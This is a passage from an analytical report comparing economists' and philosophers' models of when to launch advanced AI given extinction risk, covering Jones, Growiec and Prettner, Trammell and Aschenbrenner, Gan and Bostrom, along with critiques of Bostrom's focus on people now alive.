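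The result reverses if AI is launched within the next few years. The benefits would begin almost at once, so discounting hardly reduces the value of having them sooner, but it removes most of the value of the long future that a catastrophe would destroy. If life with AI would be incomparably better than life now, cutting the launch risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year at ρ = 1%, compared with 10,000 years for someone who does not discount and expects humanity to last a million years. Time preference therefore weakens the case for a pause much more than Beard and Kaczmarek's conclusion suggests, but a pause can still be worthwhile. In the example of a 20% launch risk, a five-year pause is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 17.6% at the experts' median rate, or below 13.3% at Nordhaus's rate.

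## Economists' models of growth against extinction

The benefit of a successful launch has so far been assumed, for example as a life k times as good. Growth economists try to calculate it from how much richer AI might make people and how much the extra wealth would improve their lives. Charles Jones built the best-known of these models and published its final version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Its results depend heavily on η, the curvature of utility. One result seems to overturn the longtermist argument for caution, because a planner who cares more about future generations may accept a far higher risk of extinction.

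### How much danger extra income is worth

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people run it, and each of those years carries a 1% chance of extinction. People decide in advance how long to run it. All the growth and extinction risk then come at once, and survivors consume at the same high level forever, so ρ cancels out.

The choice then depends only on how people value income against life. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Jones uses this figure to value each remaining year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years, which is an expected loss of 6% of consumption in each. The gain is larger, so people should run it. As they grow richer, another 10% of consumption matters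 less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

| Curvature of utility (η) | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η = 1 (log utility), a 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich a person already is, and consumption must grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With η = 2, growth of 57% is enough. The same technology therefore justifies a one-in-three chance of ending humanity if η = 1, but only a one-in-25 chance if η = 2.

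If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% of a year's consumption, and nobody in the table should run AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the 40 years and the 33% are not estimates of what anyone should accept.

Two people with the same discount rate and the same beliefs about AI could still disagree because one is richer. At η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and should be willing to run AI at a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%.

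### Why even infinite wealth justifies little risk

Jones's second model spreads growth over time. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and much faster with it, but adopting AI carries a single immediate risk of extinction, p. The choice is between adopting AI now and never adopting it.

The model adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so a growing population makes later years count for more. Its effective discount rate, D, is the rate of time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Jones starts with D = 2%.

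Suppose AI made consumption infinite at once. If η is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. If η is greater than 1, welfare has an upper limit. At η = 2, with today's consumption as the unit, the welfare from consuming c for a year is 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth.

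The cutoff follows in two steps. Today's welfare is below the ceiling by one part in seven, or in general by 1/(1 + (η − 1)v) of the ceiling, where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Ordinary growth would close this gap anyway, at a rate of (η − 1)g₀ a year, where g₀ is growth without AI. After weighting each year by the discount rate, the average share of the gap that remains is D/(D + (η − 1)g₀). Multiplying the two gives the proportion of the future's value that AI would add, which is also the highest risk worth taking:

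p* = 1/(1 + (η − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (η − 1)g₀/D)

With η = 2, v = 6 and g₀ = 2%, the first factor is 1/7. The second factor is 1/2 at D = 2%, which gives a cutoff of 7.1%, and about 0.22 at D = 0.55%, which gives a cutoff of 3.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as D does.

Less discounting lowers the acceptable risk because it gives more weight to people in later centuries. AI would make those people only slightly better off, but a catastrophe would prevent them from existing. Someone who gives all generations equal weight should therefore be more cautious than someone who discounts later ones, even when waiting is impossible.

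At η = 2, the size of the boom has surprisingly little effect on the cutoff, which is 4.9% for growth of 10% a year and 7.1% for infinite consumption.

### What a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, studied a similar choice over a wider range of discount rates. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year and utility is logarithmic (η = 1), their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 34% at ρ = 5% and 88% at ρ = 0.2%. At η = 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of 0.28% at ρ = 3% and 0.08% at ρ = 0.2%. They write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, but their figures show this only when η is 1 or less. At higher values, patience mostly makes people more cautious, as in Jones's model.

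At η = 1.5, they find only tiny risks acceptable because they value life so highly. They set welfare at zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Replacing 430 with six raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16% at ρ = 3%, and from 0.08% to about 4% at ρ = 0.2%. Lower discounting still favours caution, but the claim that almost no risk is acceptable depends on a value of life far above those regulators use.

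Growiec and Prettner also calculated how long extinction would have to be delayed for rapid growth to be worthwhile if extinction were certain to follow. At η = 1.5 and 30% growth, the required delay is 196 years at ρ = 3%, 613 years at 1% and more than 3,500 years at 0.2%. Using Jones's value of life reduces the 196 years to about 63. An impatient planner could therefore accept the certain death of today's grandchildren in exchange for a boom, which is a version of Parfit's objection to constant discount rates.

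Six may not be the right number either. It comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, such as those of driving, which may be a poor guide to how they value avoiding a risk to everyone. The ceiling on welfare is also uncertain, since AI could create kinds of goods that money can't buy today. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good once machines can do most work. Including what they leave out could make AI look better or worse, since people might gain time for things they value or lose the sense that anyone needs them.

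### How longer lives reverse the result

AI might also cure diseases. In Jones's model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This raises the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 30% at η = 2 and D = 2%, and from 2.6% to 27% at η = 3. The increases are large because each additional year of life is worth as much as the one before, while additional wealth has diminishing returns.

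Longer lives also reverse the effect of discounting. When D falls from 2% to 0.55%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 30% to 91%. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations would therefore accept a higher risk of extinction than someone who cares less about them.

The reason is that the effective discount rate, D, includes the death rate. Halving deaths lowers D by half a percentage point, from 2% to 1.5% in the first case and from 0.55% to 0.05% in the second. At η = 2, a future at the welfare ceiling is worth 7/D, which is 14,000 when D is 0.05%. The future without AI is worth about 1,230, so a 9% chance of the future at the ceiling is worth about as much as a certain future without AI.

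Most of that 14,000 consists of additional people. Suppose births and deaths would both be 1% a year without AI, so the population stays constant and D equals ρ. If AI halves the death rate and the birth rate stays the same, the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. Half the value of this future lies more than 1,380 years away, when there would be over a thousand times as many people as today, or more than eight trillion. The 91% cutoff depends on giving those trillions of people full weight and on nothing limiting population growth.

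Jones checked whether endless population growth drives the result by assuming that the same number of people are born each year. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, which stops growing after that. Without discounting, people counting total welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones concluded that the growing population was not important, but the check supports only part of the result, because longer lives still justify a large risk but one far below 91%.

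The table applies different assumptions about births and medicine to his main example, with infinite consumption, η = 2 and a population that would be constant without AI.

| Effect of AI on length of life | Cutoff at D = 2% | Cutoff at D = 0.55% | Cutoff at D = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Death rate halves, birth rate stays the same | 30% | 91% | Any risk short of certainty |
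| Death rate halves, number of births stays the same | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| As in the row above, but ordinary medicine would achieve it in 100 years | 20% | 16% | 5% |

With a fixed number of births, less discounting still raises the cutoff, but only towards 50%. In the last row, the reversal disappears entirely. Jones compares AI with a world in which the death rate never improves, so the gain from AI lasts forever. If doctors would have halved the death rate within a century anyway, AI only brings the improvement forward. A patient planner cares little about having it a century sooner and a great deal about the centuries a catastrophe would destroy, so less discounting again favours caution.

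If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population stayed constant, longer lives would add no value in this model, and the cutoffs would return to those in the first row. The model counts total years lived, so one life of 200 years is worth the same as two successive lives of 100, which is an odd way to value a cure for cancer. Bostrom's models of people now alive count the added years as a benefit to the person who gets them, which gives a more natural reason to care about life extension.

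How much additional people should count is disputed. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony assumed that AI would raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff was 52% if each additional person counts in full, 36% if welfare rises with the logarithm of the population, and 8% if it levels off even faster. The last figure is close to Jones's result for wealth alone.

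### What the option to wait changes

These cutoffs all assume that waiting is impossible. Jones says in his conclusion that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once the risk cannot fall further.

Suppose the launch risk is 90% today and D is 0.55%, with the birth rate fixed as in Jones's example. Launching immediately is about 13% better than never launching. But if safety research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait 17 years, when the risk has fallen to 2.2%. This plan is about nine times as valuable as launching today. If research removes only 5% a year, the best wait is 45 years, and the risk at launch is 8.9%. A planner who would accept a 91% risk rather than give up AI forever therefore has no reason to accept a risk close to that when waiting is possible.

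Patient and impatient planners also disagree much less when they can wait. If they had to choose between launching now and never, a planner with D = 2% would accept a risk of up to 30%, and one with D = 0.55% would accept up to 91%. If they can wait, and the risk starts at 20%, the best wait with fast safety progress is about 9 years at D = 2% and 10 years at D = 0.55%. With slow progress, it is about 15 and 16 years.

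Less discounting favours a longer wait because it reduces the loss from having the future with AI later. But it also favours a shorter wait, because it makes that future so valuable that the years people live while waiting make up for less of the loss. At D = 2%, a year's delay reduces the value of a successful future by about 2%, and life during that year offsets about 1.3 percentage points of this. At D = 0.55%, the delay reduces the value by about 0.55%, and life during the year offsets less than 0.05 percentage points. The net losses are therefore similar, at about 0.7% and 0.5%. These figures leave out the background hazard, which would shorten every wait.

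### Paying for safety without counting future generations

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones took the development of AI as given and asked what share of national income should go to making it safer. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, Jones wrote both papers before going on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's national income in response to a virus that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. Many experts consider the danger from AI at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly income per person of about $85,000.

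How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is how much an average American's remaining life is worth in years of consumption, about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of national income on reducing the risk.

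In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. On these assumptions, people who care only about their own lives should spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with figures drawn at random from wide ranges. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When Jones gave some weight to a future population the size of today's, the average rose to 18.4%, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 15%.

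Discounting affects the best level of spending much less than it affects the longest acceptable delay. In Jones's main example, the best share to spend is 15.8% if people count only themselves. Extending the example to a constant population whose years of life count as much as ours raises that share to about 28% at ρ = 1% and 52% at ρ = 0.1%. Lowering ρ tenfold less than doubles the spending, because each additional billion removes less risk than the one before, but it makes a one-percentage-point cut in launch risk worth a delay ten times as long.

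The model's weakest assumption is how much safety spending buys, which nobody has measured. For people who consider only their own welfare, the best amount to spend would be zero if a year's national income bought only a fifth as much safety as Jones assumes, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Still, the result doesn't depend on anyone caring about the distant future, which is consistent with Shulman and Thornley's conclusion about ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The model doesn't show whether a slowdown would be a good way to buy safety, but it suggests how much one could cost and still be worthwhile, since removing a 1% risk is worth about 1.2 years of income to an average American after allowing for the ten-year wait.

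### When faster growth makes people safer

In Jones's models, people who give up AI face no danger of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If technology stops advancing in that world, the danger remains and eventually kills everyone. Civilisation can survive in the long run only if the yearly risk falls towards zero.

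If extinction risk depends on the level of technology, faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% until technology has doubled, and zero afterwards. At 2% growth, the dangerous period lasts 35 years and the total risk is 3.4%. At 4% growth, it lasts about 17 years and the total risk is 1.7%. Someone who wants humanity to survive should favour the faster path, even if they give all generations equal weight.

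Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a reason to expect safety to improve. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they give up more consumption to reduce the danger. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if η is greater than 1, because otherwise people keep valuing extra consumption too much to give up enough of it for safety.

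One simulation uses a ρ of 2%, an η of 1.5 and a present yearly risk of 0.1%. The risk rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the discount rate also raises it, because a more patient society spends more on safety, much as a richer one does. Growth and patience therefore partly substitute for each other.

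The result depends on all technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast dangerous technology advances. Humanity may survive if dangerous technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances too quickly for the protections. Supporters of slowing AI usually have a case like this in mind. They want to slow AI capabilities while safety research continues, not to slow every technology, including vaccines.

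The argument also weakens when the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than from having it. If each launch carries the same risk whenever it happens, launching sooner doesn't change the total risk. If safety research lowers the launch risk over time, as in this report's model of the best launch date, launching sooner increases the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument then applies mainly to the background hazard. In their simulation, losing ten years of progress lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 1%. A ten-year delay to AI that did similar harm would still make people safer overall if it cut the launch risk by more than about one percentage point.

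In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is usually positive and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. This result is a good reason not to assume that a world without AI is perfectly safe, but it does not show that AI companies are now moving more slowly than the safest speed.

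In Gan's 2026 model, which includes both kinds of danger, an AI company can use a delay to reduce risk with little loss to its customers. If computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. In Gan's main scenario, such a policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only slightly more productive than the minimum any such plan needs. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't put a monetary value on risk, but that loss equals about eight months of services, and Jones estimates that people would give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1% risk.

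### Whether fear of extinction makes people impatient

Jones notes that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe one difference in *The Paradox of Doom*, which is that children can take the place of individuals who die, but after extinction nobody is left to have children.

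Growiec and Prettner leave out pure time preference and ask how the risks of individual death and human extinction affect discounting. A person who cares only about themselves should discount by the chance of their own death plus the chance of extinction. A family that cares equally about all its members can subtract the birth rate from that sum, which leaves only the risk of extinction if births exactly replace deaths. In that case, with a death rate of 1% and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1% and the family at 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner place a view based on genes between these two, in which births only partly make up for deaths because a child carries half of each parent's genes.

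They conclude that people who recognise a high risk of extinction will become more impatient and therefore have less reason to invest in preventing it. This is right if the investment removes a small, fixed amount of the yearly risk. At ρ = 1%, permanently lowering the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth about 7.6 years of present welfare. Lowering it from 1.1% to 1% is worth only 2.4 years, because the remaining risk will probably end humanity fairly soon anyway.

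But people can often remove more danger when there is more of it. Eliminating a yearly risk of 0.2% is worth about 17 years of present welfare, while eliminating a yearly risk of 1.1% is worth 52. So the paradox does not apply to a policy that could end most of the danger. A high risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics makes a safe launch of AI less valuable, unless AI would remove those dangers too, but a high risk from the launch itself does not, because it does not belong in the discount rate.

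## Counting only the people alive today

Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive will usually want advanced AI sooner than someone who counts every generation, because people die far more often than civilisations end. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, noted that this person-affecting view favours speed, since people now alive may die within the century and advanced technology might save them. Bostrom gives the fullest version of this argument in his 2026 paper on timing. He had earlier argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed if every future life counts.

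### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill them at once, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. People now alive are in a similar position, since all of them will eventually die unless medicine becomes much better. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence sometimes use, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

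The analogy holds in that going without AI is not safe for any individual. It fits less well because patients choose their own operations, and one patient's death in surgery doesn't kill everyone else.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises average life expectancy when

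(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if it also made each year twice as good.

The 97% figure depends on giving a year of life in the 33rd century the same weight as next year. Under Bostrom's formulas with ρ = 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of present life and the 40 years about 18, so the cutoff falls to 44%. People may also value each extra year less the more years they already expect. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom accounts for this using a curvature from health economics that makes 35 times as many years worth only about 14 times as much. Without discounting, this lowers the cutoff to 93%. But no study has observed how people value a thousand extra years, so the true curvature over such long spans could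 be much greater.

These cutoffs are also based on death being the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch instead made people live 1,400 more years, each as bad as a year of their life is good now, the undiscounted cutoff would be 49%.

Bostrom's calculation shows only that, on its assumptions, launching at a risk below 97% would raise average life expectancy. It leaves out the option to wait, people's attitudes to risk, and who gains and who loses. Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk, and he writes that even his more detailed models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

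One reader pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same effect on average life expectancy as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. If so, we cannot judge which risks are acceptable by life expectancy alone.

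### How long existing people should wait

In the next model, safety research lowers the launch risk while people wait. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before AI, m1 the chance after a successful launch, and q the number of times better a year of life would be with AI. In the notation used here, the risk cutoff that Bostrom derives is

p* = (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/q) / (m0 + ρ + s)

If today's risk p0 is above the cutoff p*, the best wait is again ln(p0/p*)/s years. Bostrom sets m0 at 2.5% a year, or one death per 40 years of life, and m1 at 0.07% a year.

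Suppose the launch risk is 20% and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year (s = 0.223). Without discounting, and if AI lengthens life but makes it no better (q = 1), the cutoff is 9.8% and the best wait is 3.2 years. If research removes only 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is zero. If civilisation had a 0.1% chance of ending each year, someone who gives all generations equal weight would wait 17 years in the first case and 46 in the second.

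Most of this gap comes from using a person's 2.5% chance of dying instead of civilisation's 0.1% chance of ending. Even perfectly patient people who count only themselves can want AI sooner, because they might die before they benefit from it.

Bostrom's tables contain some long waits, mainly where the launch risk is very high and safety research is slow. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait without discounting is eight months at a starting risk of 20%, about nine years at 50%, and almost 16 years at 99%. If research makes no progress, launching at once is best even at a risk of 95%, because the only alternative is to go without AI.

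Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already found that people who value only their own survival should accept riskier launches than humanity as a whole should. Binder warned that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk. In Bostrom's model, if a new technique halved today's launch risk from 20% to 10%, a developer with a cutoff of 9.8% would launch after about five weeks instead of 3.2 years, with the same risk at launch.

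### Why impatience can lengthen the wait or shorten it

The table applies Bostrom's formula to a 20% launch risk, with a fifth of the remaining risk removed each year.

| ρ | Life no better with AI (q = 1) | Twice as good (q = 2) | Ten times as good (q = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.5% | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 3% | 3.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.3 years |
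| 5% | 4.0 years | 0.8 years | none |

The table shows how large the reversal described earlier can be. Raising ρ from 0 to 5% adds 0.8 years to the wait if AI would only lengthen life, but removes the wait if AI would also make life ten times as good.

If q = 1, next year will be just as good without AI as with it. AI's whole benefit is then the extra years people would live after they would otherwise have died, which for most of them are decades away. A failed launch would take away the years just ahead. Discounting shrinks the distant gain far more than the near loss. At ρ = 0, life with AI is worth 35 times as much as life without it, but at ρ = 3% it is worth only 1.8 times as much. The gamble becomes less attractive, so it makes sense to wait for better odds.

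If q = 10, the benefit starts as soon as the launch succeeds. People who wait a year spend it living a tenth as well as they could have. Impatient people particularly dislike this delay, so they accept more risk to avoid it. Raising ρ from 0 to 3% raises the risk cutoff from 10% to 19%.

The point at which the effect changes direction follows from Bostrom's formula, although he describes the reversal without giving a general threshold. A little more waiting is worthwhile as long as

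s × p > (m0 + ρ)(1 − p) − (m1 + ρ)/q

Each term is a share of the value of a successful launch. The left-hand side is how fast research lowers the launch risk. On the right, (m0 + ρ)(1 − p) is what people lose each year because some die before the launch and everyone else gets its benefits later. The last term, (m1 + ρ)/q, is the value of the life they live in the meantime, which offsets part of that loss.

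Raising ρ by one percentage point raises the loss by 1 − p points and the value of life in the meantime by 1/q points. Impatience therefore makes waiting more costly when 1 − p is greater than 1/q, and less costly when it is smaller. The two effects cancel when the launch risk p equals 1 − 1/q. Putting that risk into the condition for the best launch date gives s(q − 1) = m0 − m1. A higher ρ therefore shortens the best wait when

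q > 1 + (m0 − m1)/s

With Bostrom's death rates and a fifth of the risk removed each year, the threshold is about 1.11, so impatience favours haste if AI would make life more than about 11% better. If research removed only 5% of the risk each year, the threshold would be about 1.47. The condition does not include ρ, so whether impatience favours haste or delay is the same at every discount rate.

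Most people who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty presumably expect it to improve life by more than 11%. For them, discounting is a reason to hurry, as it usually is for someone who counts all generations. But at ρ = 3%, the cutoff stays below 20% no matter how good life with AI would be, because people who die in a failed launch never enjoy it.

### A short pause once the system exists

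The models so far assume that developers could launch today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed version divides the time before launch into stages. Before a complete system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so they remove perhaps 5% or 10% of the launch risk each year. Once they have the system, the rate rises to 70% a year for about three and a half months, then drops to 25% a year for another year. It then falls to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that.

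The table shows the best pause if the complete system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Bostrom assumes here that ρ = 3%, that life with AI would be twice as good, and that extra years have diminishing value. The last column follows from his assumed rates of progress.

| Risk of launching today | Best pause once the system exists | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
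| 1% | none | 0.8% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3% |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 9% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 20% |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 31% |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 32% |

These rates largely determine the results, but nobody has measured them. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's scenarios last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumes that progress slows at those points. If the early burst of progress lasted three years instead, the best pause would often be longer.

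Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could build the system sooner. Suppose it would normally take ten years to build, the launch risk is 20% today, and research removes 5% of it each year until the system is built. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Compared with waiting ten years and then pausing for 3.6 months, this brings the launch forward by nine years and raises the risk at launch from about 8% to 10%.

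This calculation assumes that rushing to build the system does not make it more dangerous or the later research less productive. It also assumes that developers who have raced to build the system will then pause. This last assumption is particularly doubtful if several companies finish at about the same time, and Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong.

Testing can improve on a fixed pause. Bostrom models researchers who think the launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. They test the system each time their work cuts its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. In one scenario, launching only when the results are good enough lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 23% to 21%. In another, where later safety research is faster, it shortens the pause from 6.3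 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. Both changes are improvements by the model's standard, but they are small because the simulated tests are so weak that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

### Old and young

Bostrom notes that, among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than those who are healthy and comfortable. The next table applies his formula to people with different chances of dying each year, using the 20% launch risk and fast safety progress. It leaves out discounting and assumes that longer life is the only benefit of AI.

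| Yearly chance of dying | Risk cutoff | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | none |
| 5% | 18% | 6 months |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average) | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 4.0% | 7.2 years |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 16 years |

A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects AI to give everyone. On these assumptions, they lose nothing by waiting until their own death rate begins to rise. But impatience can shorten the wait. A 20-year-old who discounts the future at 3% and expects life with AI to be ten times as good would wait less than three years.

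The table also shows a weakness in Bostrom's average. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average, but it greatly overstates how many will die soon. The 63 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies.

The best undiscounted wait lengthens from 3.2 years to nearly eight when the calculation uses actual deaths and lets the death rate rise as the present population ages. If safety research removes only 5% of the risk each year, the same change lengthens the best wait from zero to about seven years. At ρ = 3% and q = 10, the best wait rises from 0.3 years to 1.8. The best launch date is still much earlier when only existing people count than when everyone does, but the case for launching within months is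 weaker than it appears from Bostrom's tables.

Better medicine could further weaken the case for launching soon. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. They might then wait 50 years for a safer launch, with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring now. If medicine immediately lowered everyone's annual death rate to 0.07%, and AI would make life twice as good, the best wait without discounting would rise from about 3 years to 22 under fast progress. With the same improvement in life from AI, someone counting all generations would wait slightly less than 22 years if civilisation had a 0.1% chance of ending each year.

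Several readers objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would change his answer so much. This is a good objection, especially since he accepts that AI systems short of superintelligence might help bring it about. But he also points out that new treatments must pass long trials and then reach billions of people, so deaths are unlikely to fall within a few years.

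Many people think a government should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are ill or near death are badly off and cannot wait for better odds. He also reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in richer countries, despite being younger, because they die earlier.

One common idea about fairness, however, favors a much later launch. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, whereas someone who reaches that age has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On this view, an early launch would expose young people to the risk of dying early, which is the misfortune that matters most, in return for extra centuries of life that would add little.

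Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of their last year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it does not show that a person's 900th year would be worth as much to them as their 30th.

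### Leaving out future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to the whole approach and calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the argument by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted his paper, made similar complaints. One compared the paper to advice for a person who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so.

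Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own all-things-considered view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament, and that it is useful to study such parts separately. He said he had left the analysis for all generations for later, and that it might never get done. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, he agreed this was plausible.

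Some of Bostrom's conclusions sound unconditional, although his title refers to existing people and philosophers often work out what follows from views they do not hold. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future people do not count. For someone who counts them, a closer analogy would be an operation that might also kill all the patient's descendants.

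Bostrom also argued that governments already take a narrower view than his paper does, because voters care little about people who might live thousands of years from now and not much about foreigners alive today. His critics answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Both are partly right. Most policy serves present citizens, but giving future people a small weight is very different from giving them none, because extinction would affect so many of them.

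Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a 20% initial launch risk and fast safety progress, they could then wait 11 years before launch, instead of the 3.2 years that purely self-interested people would choose. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from 9.8% to 1.7%, so a fairly modest concern for the future would remove more than four-fifths of the risk.

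Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. If five generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction for a chance at very long lives, humanity would have had only a 33% chance of surviving. The comparison is not exact, since no earlier generation had a technology with a realistic chance of ending ageing, but it shows why people who benefited from their ancestors' caution might owe some caution to their descendants.

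The view also has an odd consequence for children born during a delay. If people decide today to launch in ten years, those children could die in a failed launch, but they don't count in today's decision. Anyone who applied the same view at the launch date would have to count them, because they would be alive by then.

### What existing people want

A model that gives future people no weight of their own could still include what existing people want for the future. Parents want their children to live happily, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out. Grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people might accept an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents.

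This reply works only for relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom points out that he also cares about future generations, and that Bostrom's calculation leaves this preference out even though it belongs to someone alive today. Concern for future generations does not cancel out in the same way, because people who have not been born cannot want an earlier launch for our sake. Bostrom accepts that existing people may want the world not to end, but says this belongs in the analysis he set aside.

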